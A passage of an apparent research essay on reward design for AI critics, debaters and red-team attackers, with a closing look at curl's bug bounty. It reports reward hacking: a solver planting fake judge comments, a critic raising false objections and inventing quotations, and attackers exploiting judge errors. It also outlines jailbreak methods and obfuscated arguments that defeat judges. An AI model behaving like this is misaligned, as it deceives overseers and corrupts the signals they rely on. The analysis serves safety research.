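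The model solved 7.9% of a set of difficult programming problems on its first attempt. One revision raised this to 8.4% when the model used its own untrained critiques, and to 11.8% when it used the trained critic's. The trained critic also raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-4o, from 20.6% to 23.0%.

The reward does discourage one kind of false alarm. If a program already works and the critic's complaint leads the model to break it, the critic loses its reward. The untrained critic's advice broke 1.82% of all programs, or nearly a quarter of those that had worked. The trained critic's advice broke 0.85% of all programs, or about one in nine of those that had worked.

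But a critic can still earn the full reward with a false accusation. Suppose a program sorts its data incorrectly. The critic reports a memory problem that doesn't exist and recommends starting again with another method. If the new version passes the tests, the critic gets full reward. Xie and colleagues found that revisions guided by the trained critic resembled the original programs less than those guided by the untrained critic. They interpret this as a willingness to recommend major changes when the program needs them. It would also be consistent with a critic that has learned to prompt a fresh attempt without identifying exactly what was wrong with the first.

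The opposite failure, in which the critic gets no reward for a valid criticism, may be worse. This happens if the critic correctly points out that a program is far too slow for large inputs but the model can't find a faster method. Training therefore favors reporting flaws that the model can fix, though a safety reviewer would particularly want to hear about the ones it can't.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic for judging solutions to math problems that have a definite final answer, and for how successfully wrong solutions are then revised. The critic earns 1 point for correctly saying whether a solution is right. If it correctly calls a solution wrong, it can earn up to 1 more point, depending on how many of the revised solutions reach the right answer.

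Tang and colleagues added the second reward because accurate verdicts did not reliably indicate useful criticism. After a first stage of training on examples, a critic's verdicts on one set of competition problems were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8%. But solutions revised with its help were right only 15.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% before that training. When the researchers read the critiques, they found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that its advice was vague.

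Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict raised the success rate after revision to 18.5%, and adding the reward for repairs raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger starting model, the repair reward made hardly any difference. It raised the success rate from 55.1% to 56.3% on the same problems, and on two other sets the rate stayed the same or fell slightly.

The combined reward also favors calling solutions wrong. A critic can earn at most 1 for approving a right answer but up to 2 for rejecting a wrong one. If half of the revisions would succeed, it does better by rejecting any solution it thinks has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. The critic can also earn the reward for a successful revision without explaining any flaw, by working out the answer itself and passing it on. Tang and colleagues filtered out first-stage examples in which the critique gave away the answer, but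 the second-stage reward is the same whether a critique explains the flaw or leaks the answer.

CTRL depends on tests that catch every important fault, and *RefCritic* depends on a known final answer. Neither would help much with a critique of a safety plan, because nobody can run a set of tests to check whether the revised plan is sound.

### Where nobody has the answer

Shao and colleagues went furthest in training a critic without an answer key. Experts took longer to score the AI-written proofs as they got harder, so models did all the scoring in the last two rounds of training. The critic examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every critique that reported an error. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported error was upheld, the proof counted as correct. Proofs with unclear results could be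 discarded or sent to an expert.

Shao and colleagues report that these automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments, though they give no figures. Mathematicians gave the final system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its solutions to the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. This is good evidence that the critic could recognize a correct proof, but weaker evidence that the flaws it reported were real.

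The procedure fails when every copy of the critic misses a flaw, because it then labels the flawed proof correct. If a later version of the critic finds the flaw, it loses its reward because it contradicts the label. Repeating the check 64 times doesn't help much, since copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws. The meta-verifier can't help either, since it examines only the errors that a critique alleges.

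Planted flaws partly solve this problem, because whoever plants a flaw knows it is there. A developer can easily plant flaws in code or proofs, whereas nobody can plant a fraud in a listed company to see which short sellers notice. Suppose a developer plants 50 bugs in a large program, and a critic finds 30 of them plus 12 others that a validator confirms. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the critic has found 60% of those too, so there were about 20 and about 8 remain. If natural bugs are only half as likely to be found, there were about 40 and about 28 remain. The test also exposes a critic that has learned to keep quiet, because it will fail to report the planted bugs too.

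The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones. In McAleese and colleagues' data, planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than natural ones, but the comparison included only natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. Nobody knows how planted bugs compare with the natural ones that everyone missed, which are the ones a developer most wants a critic to find. The programs were also short, and results on bugs that a contractor can insert in one place are weak evidence about faults spread across many files.

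A critic might also learn to spot where a human has edited model-written code instead of learning to recognize bugs. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from untouched ones, small models struggled but larger ones did steadily better, so a strong critic could earn part of its reward this way. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, so that the bugs look more like the mistakes models actually make. A developer could also give the critic some programs with harmless human edits, such as renamed variables, and count how often it reports those edits as bugs.

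## Proofs and experiments on AI debate

If nobody can check an alleged flaw directly, a developer can't reward critics for confirmed flaws. Debate instead bases the reward on a judge's verdict, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Debaters are the AI critics whose incentives are most like an activist short seller's, because they earn their reward by convincing others. But a debater's opponent can answer an accusation before the reward is given, much as an accused company can respond during a trading halt.

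### The debate game

Irving and colleagues hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. They regard this as something to test, and give examples in which it holds. If they are right, honest debaters should beat equally skilled liars, and training debaters to win should make them honest.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. Asked how many are in each half, she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The 15 is right, so Bob disputes the 11. Alice splits it into 6 up to 75 and 5 above, and Bob disputes the 5. After a few more rounds, only the number 91 is left, and Alice has to call it prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. A dispute over the primes up to a billion would take about 30 halvings, so a judge who could never count those primes can still catch the lie by checking that Alice's counts add up and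 testing one number.

Irving and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough debate, a judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation took longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one AI proposing answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution.

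The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, Bob could always tell which half contained the lie because he knew the true count for every range, but real debaters often won't know where the lie is.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the game with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

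Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers but doesn't reveal them. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors, because there are none below a certain size and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, but finding one is too hard for either debater. So he can only say that the argument is wrong somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

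Barnes and Christiano think a judge might recognize this trick, but they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible claims that would each have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough of them, several are probably false, and the claims together can support almost any conclusion. The debater doesn't have to know which ones are false.

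Checking steps at random helps only if the argument is robust. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20. If one step is wrong, the judge has a 2% chance of checking it. If 100 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. The judge can therefore put some trust in a conclusion that only a hundred errors could overturn, but not in one that a single error could overturn. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on fragile arguments.

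Barnes and Christiano had more success with other weaknesses. Some debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Rewarding the debater whose stated probability was closer to the outcome also encouraged exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest one who says 98% in 98% of cases. They therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, under which exaggeration scores worse on average than honesty.

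### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with obfuscation by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice earns money if she can show that he is wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely her answer is to be right. She receives a small payment that is larger, on average, the higher his estimate.
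2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks her claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, both separately and together.
4. If the new estimates imply a different probability for the larger claim, Alice earns the difference for having predicted its direction, or loses it for having predicted the opposite. For example, if Bob first said 80% and his new estimates imply 50%, she earns 0.3 on average for having said "too high".
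5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with larger payments.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a human decides whether it is true, and Alice's last payment depends on the gap between that decision and Bob's estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. This protects him when neither debater knows which claim is false. For example, suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factors and splits this into ten claims about ten ranges, exactly one of which is false. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be. If Alice picks one, says his 90% is too low, and a human can check the claim, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so she gains nothing on average. Saying the estimate is too high does no better. If she knew which claim was false, she could earn 0.9 by betting against it, so Bob has to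 be about as good as she is at recognising false claims.

A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. He would then reject a correct conclusion outright, but Alice could earn only 0.1 by showing that one of the claims is certain. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the payments in each round by ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to doubts about its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε.

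An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each part can add up to certain failure. Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence can be more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. To take away their majority, Bob has to claim that 15 of the 60 are wrong. If he doesn't say which, he has to cast 25% doubt on each, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain average payment against any Bob, however powerful, if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every smaller claim. If Alice is often wrong, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold her average payment below that level, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly, provided she has stable arguments of this kind and Bob always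 responds well to her strategy. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

An honest Alice can still lose if her only argument is delicate. Many mathematical proofs are delicate, and the paper suggests having a computer check them instead. Training also takes many more debates as ρ grows. With five rounds, getting a useful signal would take on the order of 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. The proof's limit on Bob's computing power rises about eightfold with each extra claim in a step, so splitting an argument into ten claims at once would be impractical. The theorems don't show that ordinary training would lead two language models to these strategies.

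### When the judge can't see the evidence

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let the debaters reveal a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later researchers used short stories, which the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. According to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, later experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results. Khan's team found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

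Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained models to win such debates. They measured a debater's skill by how often it beat versions of itself from other stages of training. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, a co-author says that judges became significantly more accurate as debaters improved. None of the other methods they tried had this effect, including consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed.

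These results are encouraging about hidden evidence, but they are weaker evidence about hard reasoning. If the judge can't see the story, a debater may win by quoting the decisive sentence, much as a short seller is more convincing with a new document than with a new reading of old accounts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

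### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, with judges weaker at reasoning than the debaters but given the same information. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason with five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge, and did not train any of them. One copy of the debater solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy could agree or disagree with it. They scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs with the main instructions, and made no clear difference for the other two. In the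 three pairs where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, treating the critique as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

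*Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
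| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison favors the human judges because the researchers made sure that about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even after the debate, the human judges did only slightly better than chance, and a developer who trained on their verdicts would have rewarded the false side in 42 of every 100 debates. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

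An AI without an opponent did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore seems to have helped people correct themselves. Some AI judges, however, became less accurate after debates. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards.

### What models learn when they train to win

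Training to win has made problem-solving models more accurate but has mostly made critics more persuasive. The best evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. In their main experiment, a single model learns to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

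Alice, the solver, answered at best 74.7% of new problems correctly when trained with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. Without a critic, she learned to deceive the judge, for example by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her responses contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The critic raised her peak accuracy only slightly, but it kept her accuracy near that peak, which matters because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

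Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because his reward favored objecting. If Alice is right and all eight votes go to her, an honest Bob earns nothing. A false objection that wins two of the votes earns him 0.25, and one that convinces nobody leaves him no worse off than honesty.

Some of Bob's objections were fair, such as those about steps Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the weak judge more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

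In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob directly for saying whether Alice's answers were right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. But he improved slowly when they rewarded him only if he convinced the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

Their paper also discusses a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who likewise found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

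It isn't clear that critics need training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques added no measurable benefit. The main tests covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small effect. The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary trials, in which critics that did not learn alongside the solver brought no improvement.

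### How far a human verdict can carry the reward

These training runs used AI judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that human judges would be harder to sway, though they might resist some tricks that work on models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI still led by about 4 points after debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

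The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (0.05).

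A debater whose reward depended on such listeners would gain more from adding claims than from checking them. The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. A reward fixed at the end of the conversation would have reflected all 12.9 points, just as a short seller who covers at the day's low keeps the profit after the price recovers.

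The experiment differs from debate in ways that make it a harsh test. Nobody argued against the AI, and policy questions often have no correct answer. In a debate, the opponent could point out a false claim, but an opponent with 100 words can't answer 37 claims, so both sides need strict limits. Limits alone don't make claims true. The constrained AI was less persuasive because it said less, and its listeners still couldn't check what it said.

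It is safer to base the reward on a human verdict when the debate has narrowed to something the judge can check, such as whether 91 is prime. When it ends with two long and plausible cases, the judge has to decide which sounds better. Judges' confidence is some guide to which verdicts are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but debaters would then also have a reason to make judges feel sure.

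## Red-team models and inflated attack success

A red-team model, or attacker, is rewarded for getting another model, the target, to misbehave. A classifier usually decides whether the target misbehaved, so the attacker can earn reward from the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's. Its success can therefore be faked, although it sounds harder to fake than a debater's success in winning over a judge.

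### Attack success as a reward

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described a design that later systems built on. The attacker writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the answer is offensive. The attacker's reward is −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

Perez and colleagues used a language model as an attacker, writing questions to draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" To prevent such repetition, the researchers penalized the attacker for drifting from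 its original writing, but they had to weaken the penalty to get the highest success rate.

The attacker's incentives favored repetition. If a familiar question works 40% of the time and an untried one 4%, an attacker rewarded for each success loses 90% of its expected reward each time it tries a new one. But the developer learns almost nothing from the thousandth question about invisibility.

The reward also measures how certain the classifier is, not how bad the answer is. A mild insult that the classifier is 99% sure is offensive earns five times as much as a serious threat that it is 60% sure is offensive. A harmless answer that it mistakes for an offensive one earns the full reward. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may raise many false alarms, and advised using one only to select candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

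### Paying for novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a reward for prompts that differ from the attacker's earlier ones in both wording and meaning. Against chatbots, this attacker found more prompts that succeeded, and more varied ones, than an attacker trained without the novelty reward. Making the attacker's writing more random did not produce the same variety.

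They also tried it on a Llama 2 chat model that had given no toxic replies to a standard set of test prompts. The attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier called toxic. The four replies printed in the paper's main text all read as odd rather than toxic. One, which the classifier rated 51% likely to be toxic, told a user that college football is not a real activity. Another, rated 94%, told a user that the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model. A novelty reward doesn't prevent such false alarms, and it may produce more of them by making the attacker search more widely.

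In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first had a model write many specific goals, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime. They then trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo with different rewards. In the table, a higher diversity score means more varied attacks.

| What the attacker was rewarded for | Attacks that drew an unsafe answer | Diversity | Attacks that met their specific goal |
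|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers only | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Unsafe answers and novelty, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 1% |
| Unsafe answers, the specific goal, and staying close to a varied set of examples | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| The same, plus differing from its own previous attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 3% |

The low numbers in the last column are probably due to the attacker's reward being the average of two scores, one from a general moderation tool and one from a model that checked the specific goal. The attacker could get half the maximum reward by maximizing the moderation score and ignoring the goal, which is largely what it did.

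When a reward adds the scores for success and novelty, a completely new attack that fails still earns the novelty bonus. Multiplying the two scores would have given no reward to an attack that ignored the goal. Beutel and colleagues multiplied them because they found that this best kept the attacker from giving up on either.

The attacker could also fake novelty by padding its prompts with arbitrary text, so Beutel and colleagues penalized length. Attacks trained with the earlier novelty reward scored as fairly diverse but looked much alike to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on.

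### Jailbreaks with useless answers

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model answers it despite being trained to refuse. One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. Many researchers had been counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

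Their own grader, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the target refused, and how specific and convincing its answer was. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two run from 0 to 1. A fairly convincing answer with no specific information (0.5 and 0) scores 0.25. A grader that only looks for refusals would give it 1.

Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with scores from several graders. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48, and an earlier set of grading instructions for GPT-4 overstated it by 0.21. The StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01. The refusal search also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

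The reason seems to be that jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer also tend to make it less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions, which it has no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

The targets were still vulnerable. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on average against each of three well-known models. Loose scoring made it hard to tell which attacks exposed real flaws.

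### Counting repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The study gave the new method 392 attempts per request and the older method only one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

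Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, a judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them wasn't a failure.

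### How often harm judges are wrong

A judge lowers the measured success rate when it misses harmful answers and raises it when it wrongly flags harmless ones. Missed and mistaken confirmations distort the confirmation rate of short reports in the same way.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an attacker that uses the same judge to guide its attacks and to decide whether they succeeded. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations to test the judge, which missed about 15% of violations and wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless answers. At those error rates, a target that actually fails half the time would appear to fail 48.5% of the time. But one that fails only 5% of the time would appear to fail 16% of the time, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes would be false alarms. As a target becomes safer, a larger share of the attacker's reward comes from the judge's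 mistakes.

Two equally safe targets can also look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both targets fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each one's answers, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge mostly misses harm in the first target's answers and mostly raises false alarms about the second's.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. An attacker trained with one of these models as its judge would get no reward for many of its real successes.

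Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. For the classifier, this turns 95% into 79%. Correcting for missed harm as well requires dividing the result by the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. One of the small models caught 17% of harmful answers, and 94% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 54%.

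These corrections work only if the error rates come from similar attacks on a similar target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including the classifier that did well in Gao's study, on answers that people had labelled. When half the answers were harmful, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was hard because it included only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out plain refusals. But flagged answers are the ones that matter here, because an attacker is rewarded for them.

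Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Optimizing an attack for longer did not consistently produce answers that people rated as more harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relied on sampling many answers had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that trained attackers often raised their score without achieving the real aim, and it recommends examining what the attacks do as well as how they score.

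### Training the attacker and defender together

An attacker trained against a target that never changes will keep earning reward for exploiting the same weakness. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model to play both attacker and defender, so that an attack stops earning reward once the defender learns to resist it. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in joint training.

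The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request. It wins if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker loses points if its rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, all of the defender's answers would be safe according to the judge. To check that the defender hadn't just learned to get good ratings from that judge, they tested it with other judges and with benchmarks that have their own labels, and it still improved. That is reassuring, though different judges can miss the same flaws.

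*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes separate attacker and defender models whose goals are not treated as exact opposites. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trained two models, with separate scores for the attack, the wording of the prompt and the defender's helpfulness. They had to add simple checks against cheating, such as giving the attacker no credit for its prompt if it appears to be answering the harmful request itself. The table shows their comparison of defenders that all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

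| Defender | Harmful answers on a standard test | Harmful answers to jailbreaks from the internet | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16.8% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | 4.7% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

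These figures are hard to compare precisely. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues measured their defender at 22.2% in the second column and 96.0% in the third.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' training, the attacker again settled on a few kinds of attack, even though the defender kept changing. The researchers suspect this is why their defender did worse on jailbreaks from the internet. Two existing methods for keeping a model's word choices varied did not fix the problem, so the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

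Most of these attackers still get their reward from an automated judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker whose judge uses a checklist written by another model for each goal. In one version, the target is also the judge. This avoids running a separate judge, but if the target doesn't detect a harm, it may also fail to reward the attacker for finding it.

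### What to pay for

The table shows how many points an attacker would earn under five payment rules if a validator had confirmed every failure and rated its severity from 1 to 10.

| What the attacker found | Per success | Per new kind | By severity | By severity, once per kind | Per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 versions of one weakness, severity 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Three different weaknesses, severity 3 each | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
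| One weakness of severity 10 that nobody can fix yet | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Rewarding a red-team model by severity doesn't discourage it from repeating an attack unless each kind of failure counts only once. Somebody then has to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Comparing their wording is a poor test, since the attacker can pad its prompts to make them look different. A better test is to patch the target against one attack and see whether the other still works. Training the attacker and target together does something similar without requiring anyone to define a "kind" of failure, because attacks that share a weakness should stop earning rewards at about the same time.

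StrongREJECT's score measures how fully the target model answered, so detailed instructions for a minor fraud can score as high as detailed instructions for a poison. A developer would have to rate the severity of the potential damage separately.

Rewarding the attacker for each fix encourages it to report failures that the developer can understand and reproduce. But the attacker earns nothing for the most serious weakness in the table, just as a critic rewarded for successful repairs earns nothing for a flaw that the model can't repair. This scheme can also reward false alarms if the developer "fixes" them by making the target refuse more requests. Liu and colleagues tested one defense that almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but it also cut the share of harmless, suspicious-sounding requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. A fix should therefore count only if the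 target still answers harmless requests of the same kind.

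## What happened when bug reports were paid for

Bug bounties usually pay more for serious flaws, and only the first person to report a flaw is paid. This is close to paying by severity, once for each kind of flaw. The open-source project curl ran a bounty from April 2019 until January 2026. It then stopped paying but kept accepting reports, so the periods with and without a reward can be compared.

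### Curl with and without a bounty

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the program in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and earlier blog posts. People reported suspected vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for software owners. Seven curl maintainers decided whether each one was real and how serious it was. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. The program paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

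By October 2024 the team had received 477 reports, of which 73 described vulnerabilities and 92 described ordinary bugs. Most of the rest took only minutes to dismiss. AI made reports harder to dismiss, because a long, well-written report about a flaw that doesn't exist can take hours to disprove. In 2025 fewer than one report in 20 was correct.

| Period | Paid | Where people reported | Number of reports | Share confirmed | Reports read per real flaw |
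|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 7 a month | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% | More than 20 |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer | Not given | Not given |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |

Three or four curl maintainers work on each report, for perhaps half an hour each and sometimes much longer. Even at half an hour each, together they spent 10 to 13 hours per real flaw before 2025 and at least 30 to 40 hours in 2025. Some have only about three hours a week for the project.

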